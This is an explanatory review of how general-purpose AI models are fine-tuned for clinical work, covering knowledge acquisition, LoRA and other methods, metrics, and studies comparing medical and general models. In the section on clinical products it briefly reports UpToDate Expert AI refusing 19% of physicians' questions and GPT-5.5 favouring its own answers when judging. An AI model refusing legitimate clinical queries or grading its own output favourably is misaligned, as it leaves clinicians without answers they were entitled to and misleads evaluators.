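# Fine-tuning general-purpose AI models for new clinical contexts: how far medical knowledge transfers and where it fails

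## General-purpose models, medical knowledge and the ways to adapt them

A general-purpose model is trained on broad data rather than specifically for medicine. It may be a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Such models can still answer many medical questions because broad data contain a good deal of medicine. Hospitals, researchers and companies that want a tool for a clinical job, such as summarising discharge letters or reading chest X-rays, often adapt one of these models. A common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the job. This changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. How much adaptation a job needs depends on how much of the relevant medical knowledge the weights already contain, and on whether the model's output reflects that knowledge when a clinician needs it.

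### How medical knowledge gets into the weights

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable, so nobody has to label the text. A model predicts the next word after "the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes is" much better if its weights link the phrase to metformin, and training on trillions of tokens creates many such links.

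Companies seldom publish their training text, so the best evidence of what it contains comes from open collections. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research articles from PubMed Central (the archive of the US National Library of Medicine), open textbooks and web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens by topic. Health made up 6.5% of it, or roughly 13 billion tokens, and 14.3% after a filter selected pages of educational value. The topic labels don't indicate whether a page is accurate.

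In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented people and events into the training text of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model. They used invented facts so that the model could not have seen them before. Each time a passage appeared, the probability of the correct completion jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. The model retains a fact only if it recurs often enough for the gains to exceed the forgetting, which would explain why models do badly on rare facts.

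*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a test of how many exposures small models need to learn a fact, again using invented facts. Accuracy climbed steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Larger models probably need fewer, since Chang and colleagues saw a bigger gain per exposure with seven billion weights than with one billion. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that in natural text too, the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. None of these experiments used medical facts in particular, but medical facts vary widely in how often they appear in text. Thousands of pages repeat the treatment of asthma, while a metabolic disorder with forty known patients may have only a few case reports. Guideline changes made after the training text was collected don't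 appear in it at all.

### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to use it when answering a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in a controlled experiment in *Physics of Language Models*. They pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could recite the text but answered almost none of the test questions, and changing the fine-tuning settings did not help. Accuracy rose sharply when the biographies had appeared in several wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wording led the models to link each fact to the person's name, whereas models trained on one wording encoded the fact across the surrounding words and could not retrieve it when questioned.

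Large commercial models have a milder form of the same problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original passage, and as known only if the model correctly answered all four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Requiring four correct answers is strict, and this accounts for some of the gap between storage and recall.

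With smaller open models, researchers can examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a simple classifier on that activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. It did this better than the model's own output probabilities, by 40% on average, with a range from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

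Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, looked for a clinical counterpart. One of their cases is a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. In a direct probe, the model judges whether it is true that this dose is contraindicated because failing kidneys raise the risk of lactic acidosis. In the main task, the model gets the same patient and a claim that the treatment will control her blood sugar and protect her kidneys, which it should reject. Six models from 2024 and 2025 scored 92% on the direct probes and 25% on the main tasks, with only 4% on the type that includes the metformin case. The size of the gap is somewhat doubtful, because there were only ten items of each type and "reject" is a debatable label for some of them. Metformin may well lower this woman's blood sugar while it endangers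 her, for example. Still, a model could plausibly recognise a contraindication when asked directly but miss it in a patient's case, which would be dangerous.

### Drawing out knowledge, adding it, and teaching a skill

Adaptation can therefore mean three different things. Sometimes the model's weights already contain the fact, and adaptation draws it out. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open medical models that Google made from its general-purpose Gemma 3, says of the later stages of training that knowledge from pretraining "needs to be surfaced". Sometimes the fact is missing, as with a drug approved last month, and has to be added. And sometimes the model has the facts but lacks a skill, such as writing a report in a hospital's format or fitting a protocol to a patient with four other illnesses. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) similarly sorts its test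 questions into those that involve recalling medical knowledge and those that involve reasoning about a particular patient.

The remedy depends on whether a model lacks medical knowledge or the ability to apply it. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) counted 178 failures across 148 NHS patients. Only 25 were factual, such as gaps in pharmacology knowledge or misapplied guidelines. In the other 86%, the system was overconfident, ignored the patient's circumstances or misunderstood how care works in practice. More drug facts would have prevented few of those failures.

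Test scores alone rarely show which kind of change fine-tuning has produced. A model that gains five points on exam questions after fine-tuning on other exam questions may have learned some medicine, become better at retrieving knowledge it already had, or merely learned to answer with a single letter. Experiments that use invented or changed facts avoid this ambiguity, and they show that new facts are hard to teach by fine-tuning.

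### The ways to adapt a model

The methods below are listed in order of the computing power they need, from least to most. The order is approximate because completely retraining a small model takes less computing power than adjusting a very large one.

Prompting changes a model's input but not its weights. In zero-shot prompting, the user only describes the task. In few-shot prompting, the user also adds a few worked examples, such as three radiology reports with the correct codes. Prompting can draw out knowledge the model already has and show it a format, but because the weights don't change, the model retains nothing from the prompt after the session ends. On its *MedGemma* page for developers, Google says that careful prompting may be enough for some uses, and asks for the same validation of a prompted model as of a retrained one.

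Retrieval adds a search step, in which software finds relevant documents, such as a current guideline or the patient's earlier notes, and puts them in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to rely on memory. This is the easiest way to keep up with changing facts, and it makes the model less likely to hallucinate, which means to produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Its main weakness is that the search can miss relevant documents. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, argue that discussion of clinical AI focuses on invented statements and neglects omissions. If the search misses a ten-year-old note about a penicillin allergy, the model can correctly summarise everything it received and still mislead the doctor.

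Supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, uses pairs of an input $x$ (a clinical note, for example) and a wanted output $y$ (its diagnosis codes). Training looks for weights $\Phi$ that make the following loss small:

$$L(\Phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the wanted output and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gives 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training corrects the model most on the tokens it gives the lowest probability. This is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, except that the loss covers only the wanted output.

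LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheap way to lower that loss. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and train a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer chooses the rank $r$, which is a small number. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the behaviour of the base model (the model being adapted). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training would adjust 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 16, LoRA adjusts 4,096 × 16 in $B$ and 16 × 4,096 in $A$, a total of 131,072, or 1/128 as many.

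For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hospital could therefore keep one base model and a small file for each department. On general language tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning. QLoRA reduces memory use further by storing the fixed weights at lower numerical precision. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026) describes using QLoRA in a medical imaging competition to adapt the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, to caption images and tag them with standard medical concept codes.

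Full fine-tuning lowers the same loss by changing every weight. It needs much more memory and produces a full copy of the model for each task.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not need example responses to imitate. The model writes its own answers, a program compares the final result with the known one, and training makes the successful answers more likely. This takes more computing because the model must generate text before learning from it. Google's MedGemma team found that it generalised better than supervised fine-tuning on image tasks and used it for all later training on images. *Med-R³* (2025) combines it with retrieval, so that the model also learns when to search. The method is limited to answers that a program can check, such as a multiple-choice letter. There is no simple way for a program to mark advice to a frail patient with conflicting wishes.

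Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training on a large body of text or images from one field, usually before any fine-tuning. It takes the most data and usually the most computing. Developers often mix in some of the original data to protect the model's general abilities. For the smaller MedGemma model, medical images with their text had a weight of only 10% in the mixture. The team added no medical text without images at this stage, because Gemma 3's training text was already large and general. They added medical text later through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger model's outputs.

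### A short history of medical models

The first medical models, in 2019, were BioBERT, trained further on biomedical papers, and ClinicalBERT, trained on American hospital notes. Both were small by present standards, and researchers fine-tuned them for narrow tasks such as finding disease names in text. A few years later, Google's Med-PaLM, a large model, wrote free-text answers and passed questions in the style of the US licensing exam, but outsiders could not download it. Open models adapted from general-purpose ones followed: Meditron from Llama 2, BioMistral from Mistral, and LLaVA-Med for images. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen such models with their bases, and most did not consistently outperform them. MedGemma appeared in 2025, and Mohta and Golden (2026) announced its successor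 on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing MedGemma 2*. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), the small version correctly answers 82.3% of MedQA's licensing-exam questions, against 69.1% for its predecessor. The base model also changed, from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, so the rise does not show how much the medical training contributed.

### Four kinds of new clinical context

What counts as "new" for a model varies, and evidence about one kind of novelty may say little about another.

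Medicine itself can change, as when a new disease appears or a guideline is revised. A model whose training text ended in 2019 has no information about COVID-19. The training data for Med42, a medical model, included a collection of papers on the disease. A revised guideline poses a different problem because the model's weights still encode the old advice, which may have appeared thousands of times in the training text.

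Fine-tuning can help a model with a new task even when the medicine stays the same. MedGemma could already answer questions about illness, but fine-tuning it to find a particular item in a patient's electronic record halved its errors on that task.

A new clinical context can involve a new kind of data. The first MedGemma was trained on CT and MRI scans only as single flat slices. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes added training on whole three-dimensional scans and on complete microscope slides of tissue. Even familiar kinds of image, such as CT, MRI and ultrasound, differ in resolution, contrast and noise (Jiao, Hao and colleagues, *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*, 2026).

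Finally, the patients or the health system can be new. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* took models trained partly on American hospital notes and fine-tuned them on records from South Asia. Tests for such settings can be small. The MedGemma team's evaluation included just 25 questions from a pan-African medical set, so each answer changed the score on that set by four points.

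All four produce distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Projects often involve several at once. If a clinic in Lahore buys a new scanner and wants a model to draft reports from its scans, the population, the data and the task are all new to the model.

### How researchers measure the result

Every score compares the model's answers with a clinical standard: a current guideline, a confirmed diagnosis or the agreed judgement of specialists. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it is misleading when a condition is rare. If 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, a model that never reports one is 95% accurate even though it misses all 50.

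F1 avoids this by ignoring the healthy patients whom the model correctly leaves alone. Say a model flags 60 of the X-rays and is right about 40. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 40/60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 40/50, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

When there are several conditions, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the plain average, called macro F1, so that a rare condition counts as much as a common one.

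AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when a model gives a risk score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome scores higher than a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 50%. If two patients with sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

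AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, it would stay at 83%, but a doctor who read the scores as probabilities would then be badly misinformed. Calibration captures this error by measuring how closely the stated probabilities match how often the model is right. If a model gives each of 100 diagnoses a probability of 80%, about 80 should prove correct. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident, and a hospital that lets it act alone at 80% or above will accept 40 mistakes among these diagnoses instead of the 20 it planned for.

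## Medical models compared with the general-purpose models they came from

Researchers can learn what medical training adds by comparing a medical model with its own base model. The two have the same architecture and number of weights and differ only in the medical training, so any real difference in their scores must come from that training. Many published comparisons are less controlled. If a medical model with 70 billion weights beats a general-purpose model with 7 billion, the extra weights may explain the result. Even a comparison with the base model measures only the total effect of the medical training, which may add knowledge while making the model worse at following instructions.

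### Questions with fixed answers

Jeong and colleagues tested twelve such pairs, ten of language models and two of vision-language models, with 7 to 70 billion weights per model. Most of the medical models had been trained further on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A few had been trained mainly on exam questions and flashcards. The tests included 22 sets of text questions and eight sets of questions about images. Eight of the text sets were based on hospital notes, with questions such as whether a patient had diabetes or what an abbreviation stood for. The other text sets tested medical knowledge, mostly with exam questions.

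A model's score can depend on trivial features of the prompt, so the researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They combined each of eleven layouts, ten randomly generated and one written by hand, with ten sets of three worked examples, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on a separate set of questions. For one set of exam questions, the layouts they chose for the medical model Clinical-Camel and its base model, Llama 2, differed mainly in the punctuation around the word "Question".

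They also checked whether each difference could be luck. For a test of $n$ questions, the difference in accuracy is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(m_i - g_i\right)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the medical model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $g_i$ is the same for the general-purpose model. The researchers drew $n$ questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated $\Delta$. They did this 10,000 times, a procedure called the bootstrap. If the middle 95% of the results lay entirely above zero, the medical model won, and if they lay entirely below, it lost. Anything else was a tie. Suppose that on 300 questions the medical model alone is right 30 times and the general-purpose model alone is right 24 times. The medical model leads by two points, but the 95% range runs from about −3 to +7, so this is a tie.

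The table gives the share of comparisons that the medical models won, tied and lost.

| Questions | Setting | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Hospital notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Hospital notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
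| Hospital notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
| Images | No examples | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Images | Three examples | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |
| Images | After fine-tuning | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

The worst result, on hospital notes with three worked examples in the prompt, comes from only 30 comparisons, of which the medical models won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. Most of the notes were too long to fit in a prompt alongside the examples, which left three sets of questions, two of them about abbreviations.

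Some of the losses also had little to do with medicine. In the main analysis, a model had to write out its answer in a recognisable form. Jeong and colleagues also tried a second method, taking the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, so that it couldn't lose marks by rambling. On knowledge questions without examples, this cut the medical models' losses from 34.8% to 14.6%, while their wins rose only to 16.9%. BioMedGPT-LM went from losing on all eight sets of hospital-note questions to winning on four. Medical training had apparently made some models worse at answering in the required form, and the second method removed much of that handicap but didn't reveal much extra knowledge.

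Some of the wins have a similar explanation. Without examples, Clinical-Camel beat Llama 2 on seven of the eight hospital-note sets, but this version of Llama 2 had no training in following instructions, while Clinical-Camel had trained partly on conversations. When both models received three examples of what an answer should look like, Clinical-Camel lost on two of the three remaining sets and won on none. Med42, another medical version of Llama 2, still won on two of the three, so its medical training may have helped with more than following instructions.

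The medical models had their best result when both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the task itself. On knowledge questions they never lost and won just over half the time, but their accuracy was only 1.6 points higher on average. On hospital notes, both kinds of model did well and scored nearly the same. Several of those datasets had fewer than 500 training examples, so a hospital with a similar task and a few hundred labelled notes could probably start from a general-purpose model and lose little. The researchers used LoRA for nearly all of this fine-tuning and didn't test full fine-tuning, which might give a different result. They also tested only questions with fixed answers, so their results don't cover writing a discharge letter or advising a patient.

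### Where the earlier gains came from

Developers of medical models had usually reported clear improvements. Jeong and colleagues checked the nine papers that introduced the models in their study. Six compared the medical model with its base, none fully accounted for the effect of the prompt, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers repeated their analysis in the looser way, using the same models and test questions. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, gave the same prompt to its base model, and counted whichever had the higher raw score as the winner. With no worked examples, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on knowledge questions, from 28.0% to 60.0% on hospital notes, and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images.

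Each shortcut can reverse a conclusion by itself. On knowledge questions with three examples, Clinical-Camel won none of its comparisons when each model had its own prompt. When the researchers chose the prompt for Clinical-Camel alone, it won 54.5%, even with significance testing. The significance test mattered more for LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model. Without the test, its share of wins with three examples rose from 12.5% to 62.5%, because most of its leads were small.

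Prompts and luck don't explain every result that favours medical models. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reported that medical models consistently beat general-purpose models of the same size on reasoning questions. Its prompts came from trials on Llama 2, a general-purpose model in the comparison, so they are unlikely to have favoured the medical models. However, one of the medical models, MedAlpaca, was built from the first Llama, so comparing it with Llama 2 does not compare it with its own base model. Another, Clinical-Camel, had trained on 4,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of licensing-exam questions that was also one of the tests. Its higher MedQA score may reflect practice on similar questions more than wider medical knowledge.

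### Journal cases and clinical documents

Exam collections have been online for years, and developers often train on them. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) therefore used material that medical models were unlikely to have been fine-tuned on. They chose 347 multiple-choice case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 140 from *JAMA*, and expected the medical models to do better.

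OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model with 8 billion weights, answered 30% of the NEJM cases correctly, compared with 64.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the JAMA cases, the scores were 17.9% and 57.1%. The 70-billion-weight models scored almost the same on the NEJM cases, with OpenBioLLM-70B at 74.1% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 74.6%.

The gap between the small models probably overstates the harm from medical training. According to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B came from the plain version of Llama 3, before Meta had trained it to follow instructions. The gap therefore reflects both OpenBioLLM's medical training and its lack of Meta's instruction training. Even so, when Jeong and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with its true base on knowledge questions without examples in the prompt, it won none of the comparisons and lost 53.8% of them. The comparison between the 70-billion-parameter models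 isolates the effect of medical training better, since OpenBioLLM-70B did come from the instruction-trained version.

The same kind of mismatch may explain why two studies seem to disagree about BioMistral. Dorfner and colleagues found that it scored 37.2% on the NEJM cases, while Mistral scored 46.4%. In the paired study, however, BioMistral was the only medical model that did better than its base on knowledge questions both with and without examples. BioMistral was built from version 0.1 of Mistral's instruction-trained model, but Dorfner and colleagues compared it with version 0.2.

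Some scores were too low to measure medical knowledge. Meditron-7B got 4.9% of the multiple-choice NEJM cases right, worse than guessing. It produced incomprehensible text until the researchers rearranged the prompt, and many of its later answers were probably unusable too. Med42, by contrast, clearly beat the chat version of Llama 2, by 56.5% to 43.5%.

The medical models had more trouble with documents. In one task, models answered questions about long patient records and had to recognise when a record did not contain the answer instead of inventing one. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 91.7% and OpenBioLLM-70B scored 62.9%, although the two had been level on the NEJM cases. In assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, Llama's F1 for exact matches was 19.7% and OpenBioLLM's was 7.4%. Both scores are too low for unsupervised coding, but the medical training had clearly not helped. On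 a shorter task, judging whether a statement followed from a sentence in a clinical note, OpenBioLLM scored 80.9% and Llama scored 79.4%.

*Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger comparison. It tested 12 medical models and their general-purpose counterparts on six clinical tasks, and 11 of the 12 medical models did worse. The researchers point out that earlier favourable results relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. Amin Dada and Jens Kleesiek worked on both studies, so the two findings are not fully independent.

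All these models are now old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. Most of the medical models were small efforts compared with the training of their base models, so a company with more data and computing power might do better.

### MedGemma and Gemma 3

Google had both when it made MedGemma from Gemma 3. It also did much more than train the model on additional medical papers. For the language training, it used a larger model's answers to exam questions and to 200,000 synthetic medical questions, then applied reinforcement learning. It also trained the 4-billion-parameter version on more than 33 million medical images with text, the great majority of them small patches of tissue slides.

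The table uses figures from the *MedGemma Technical Report* and separates out-of-distribution tests from tests that resemble the training data. Google marked a test as out-of-distribution if it had used none of the test's data at any stage of development. Scores are accuracy, except for the chest X-rays, where they are macro F1.

| Test | Resembles training data? | Size | MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Difference in points |
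|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam (MedQA) | Yes | 4B | 64.4% | 50.7% | +13.7 |
| Licensing exam (MedQA) | Yes | 27B | 87.7% | 74.9% | +12.8 |
| Harder text questions (MedXpertQA) | No | 4B | 14.2% | 11.6% | +2.6 |
| Harder text questions (MedXpertQA) | No | 27B | 25.7% | 15.7% | +10.0 |
| Simulated patients from hospital records | No | 27B | 46.0% | 35.2% | +10.8 |
| Questions about synthetic patient records | No | 27B | 86.3% | 84.2% | +2.1 |
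| Retinal photographs | Yes | 4B | 64.9% | 14.4% | +50.5 |
| Tissue slides | Yes | 4B | 69.8% | 37.1% | +32.7 |
| Skin photographs | Yes | 4B | 71.8% | 52.5% | +19.3 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | No | 4B | 48.1% | 32.6% | +15.5 |
| Chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) | No | 4B | 50.1% | 32.0% | +18.1 |
| Harder image questions (MedXpertQA) | No | 4B | 24.4% | 22.3% | +2.1 |

On text, the small model's large gain on the licensing exam mostly did not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Google had trained it on 9,275 other questions from the same exam collection, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with the type of question. The 27-billion-parameter model is stronger evidence that medical training helps. It gained ten points on the unfamiliar questions and nearly eleven in a simulation where it had to question a patient, order tests and reach a diagnosis. Its licensing-exam score may not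 be directly comparable with Gemma 3's, because Google used extra computing when answering (test-time scaling) to get it and lists no such help for Gemma 3.

The image results are stronger. MedGemma had trained on about 231,000 chest X-rays from one collection, and its advantage carried over to two collections outside its training data. Gains of 15 and 18 points are too large to attribute to a favorable prompt or a small sample. But the new collections were still chest X-rays, and many of the findings to identify were familiar. On the harder image questions, which span general medicine, MedGemma gained only two points. Training on tens of millions of tissue patches also did not prepare it for every pathology task. On one unfamiliar collection, it scored an F1 of only 32.8% before task-specific fine-tuning raised it to 94.5%.

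Google also measured how much general ability the models lost in medical training. On MMLU Pro, a hard test of general subjects, the small model fell from 43.6% to 39.1% and the large one from 67.5% to 60.2%. On an easier multilingual test, the changes were one point or less. Google calls the decreases minor, but the large model's seven-point loss would matter to a hospital that also wanted to use it for general office work.

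Google tested its own model, generally ran each example once, and did not test these differences for significance. Its comparison is therefore less strict than Jeong and colleagues' and may exaggerate the smaller gains. MedGemma's advantage on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays would remain after any reasonable correction. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma also beat Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on retinal photographs, where Gemini scored 27.7%, and on tissue slides.

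### Clinical products and frontier models

Many doctors choose between a commercial product made for clinicians and a leading general-purpose model, rather than between a medical model and its base. Comparing such a product with a general-purpose model is not a paired test, because the companies keep their designs private and the models may differ in size, training and access to retrieval. The comparison can show which tool gives better answers, but not whether medical training is the reason.

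In June 2026, a team at NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of two clinical products, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, with three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dennstädt's *Medicine*, a report for the German technology site heise, describes the three tests the team used. On 500 licensing-exam questions, the general-purpose models scored 90.2% to 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. Claude answered three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence. The gap was wider on 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores free-text answers against criteria written by physicians. The general-purpose models scored 77.0 to 88.0 points on these tasks, and the clinical products scored 61.3 to 62.6.

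The third test used 100 questions that doctors had put to an internal GPT system at NYU Langone. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each one. The general-purpose models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general-purpose models refused 1% to 3%. According to Dennstädt, the NYU team suspected that broader training data and faster development gave the general-purpose models their advantage, but couldn't confirm this without access to the products' designs.

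OpenEvidence called for a retraction. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company argued the general-purpose models had already seen the public test questions, a problem the journal's peer reviewers had also raised. The company also alleged that the researchers had wanted access to its system to build a competitor. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required. The 100 questions from doctors avoid most of the contamination problem, and two outside experts told Spichak that they were the most compelling part of the study. One of the experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi, added that the rating method would favour fluent, conversational models.

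A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), soon found the opposite. It used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, and physicians in the relevant specialty compared two anonymous answers at a time. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21.1 points.

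Each study drew its real-world questions from one side's product, and that side did better. This could explain part of the disagreement, since doctors may take different questions to different tools. But it can't explain all of it, because OpenEvidence also did better on HealthBench questions in the second study, by 14.1 points on accuracy. Physicians compared pairs of answers in that study, while a panel of three AI models scored the HealthBench answers in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues found that AI judges often ranked systems differently from physicians and that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, though the two groups generally agreed on which system was best.

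The second study also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey and collected the data, although none of the researchers worked for the company. Of the 12,000 physicians invited, 149 completed the evaluation. Answer length also affected the ratings. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Two physicians who rated the same pair of answers often disagreed, particularly about which was easier to verify.

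Tests in Chinese from November 2026 also favour medical systems, though with qualifications. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested eight general-purpose models and two medical systems on 1,536 items. All ten answered at least 97.5% of the guideline questions correctly. They earned 29% to 66% of the available points when applying guidelines to described patients, and 18% to 45% when given real laboratory reports.

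Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first overall with 56.3% of the points, followed by OpenEvidence with 44.9% and the general-purpose Kimi-K3 with 44.6%. Baichuan-M4 led on the described patients and OpenEvidence on the laboratory reports. Many points depended on naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, even though the prompt had not asked for one, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose marks. Zhao and colleagues consider it unresolved whether medical or general-purpose systems perform better, partly because they had only two medical systems and used OpenEvidence under different conditions from the rest.

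Companies have released newer general-purpose models since the three studies, so the rankings may already have changed. The near-perfect scores on guideline questions have little room to improve.

### Why medical training helps more with images

The simplest explanation for the small gains on text is that the base models had already been trained on most of the same material. Jeong and colleagues note that nearly all their medical models trained on PubMed articles, which are also in open collections often used to train general-purpose models. After fine-tuning, medical models made from Llama 3 generally had fewer wins on knowledge questions than those made from the older Llama 2, which is consistent with newer base models having more medical knowledge. The evidence is indirect, though, because Meta doesn't publish its training text. BioMistral also fits the explanation less well, since it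 trained on PubMed articles and did improve on its base model.

MedGemma's gains on text are consistent with this explanation. Google trained the model on questions and a stronger model's answers rather than on ordinary medical text, which could have taught it new facts, but also how to use knowledge it already had. The 27-billion-parameter model's gain on unfamiliar questions therefore doesn't show that training on more medical papers would have helped.

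Leaked test questions can distort a comparison in either direction. A medical model trained on the test questions gains an unfair lead. If the base model's pretraining data included the answers, its score starts high and the medical model has little room to improve on it. Dorfner and colleagues chose their journal cases to avoid the first problem, but some of those cases may still have been in Llama 3's web training data. Leakage probably inflated some early claims for medical models. It doesn't explain well why they did worse than their base models on long patient records and discharge summaries, because memorised exam answers don't help either model with those tasks.

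Images are different because general-purpose models have probably seen few of some kinds. Gemma 3 scored 14.4% on retinal photographs, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five grades of disease. This left much more room for improvement from medical training than on skin photographs, where Gemma 3 started at 52.5%. The larger general-purpose models show the same contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on retinas and tissue slides but scored 81.0% on skin, ahead of MedGemma. Skin photographs are presumably much more common on the web than retinal photographs.

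The kind of medical image a model trains on and the quality of its description could matter more than the number of images. Scarcity alone doesn't explain why the two medical vision-language models in the paired study failed to improve. LLaVA-Med trained on figures and captions from PubMed articles, and Med-Flamingo on those and on textbooks. A caption may describe why a scan matters to the article's argument without identifying what a doctor would need to find in it. Google's MedGemma used only about 42,000 images from such articles and relied mainly on X-rays, retinal photographs and images of tissue samples, paired with reports or labels. But Google also changed the base model, the image encoder and the training method, so the effect of the training images can't be isolated.

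## Experiments that vary the amount and kind of training data

Fine-tuning a medical model and its base model on the same full training set shows how well each performs with all the data, but not how much data each needs to reach that level. Most of the pairs Jeong and colleagues compared had similar final scores, but a hospital with only 50 labelled cases needs to know which model performs better with that few. To find out, researchers fine-tune each model several times, on perhaps 10 labelled cases, then 100, then 1,000, and test each version on the same unseen patients. A graph of the scores against the number of cases is called a learning curve.

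Learning curves measure transfer, because a model that already has useful knowledge needs fewer labelled cases to reach a given score. Suppose one model reaches an AUROC of 75% after 100 cases and another needs 2,000. A doctor who spends five minutes on each case would need about a day to label 100 cases and about a month to label 2,000.

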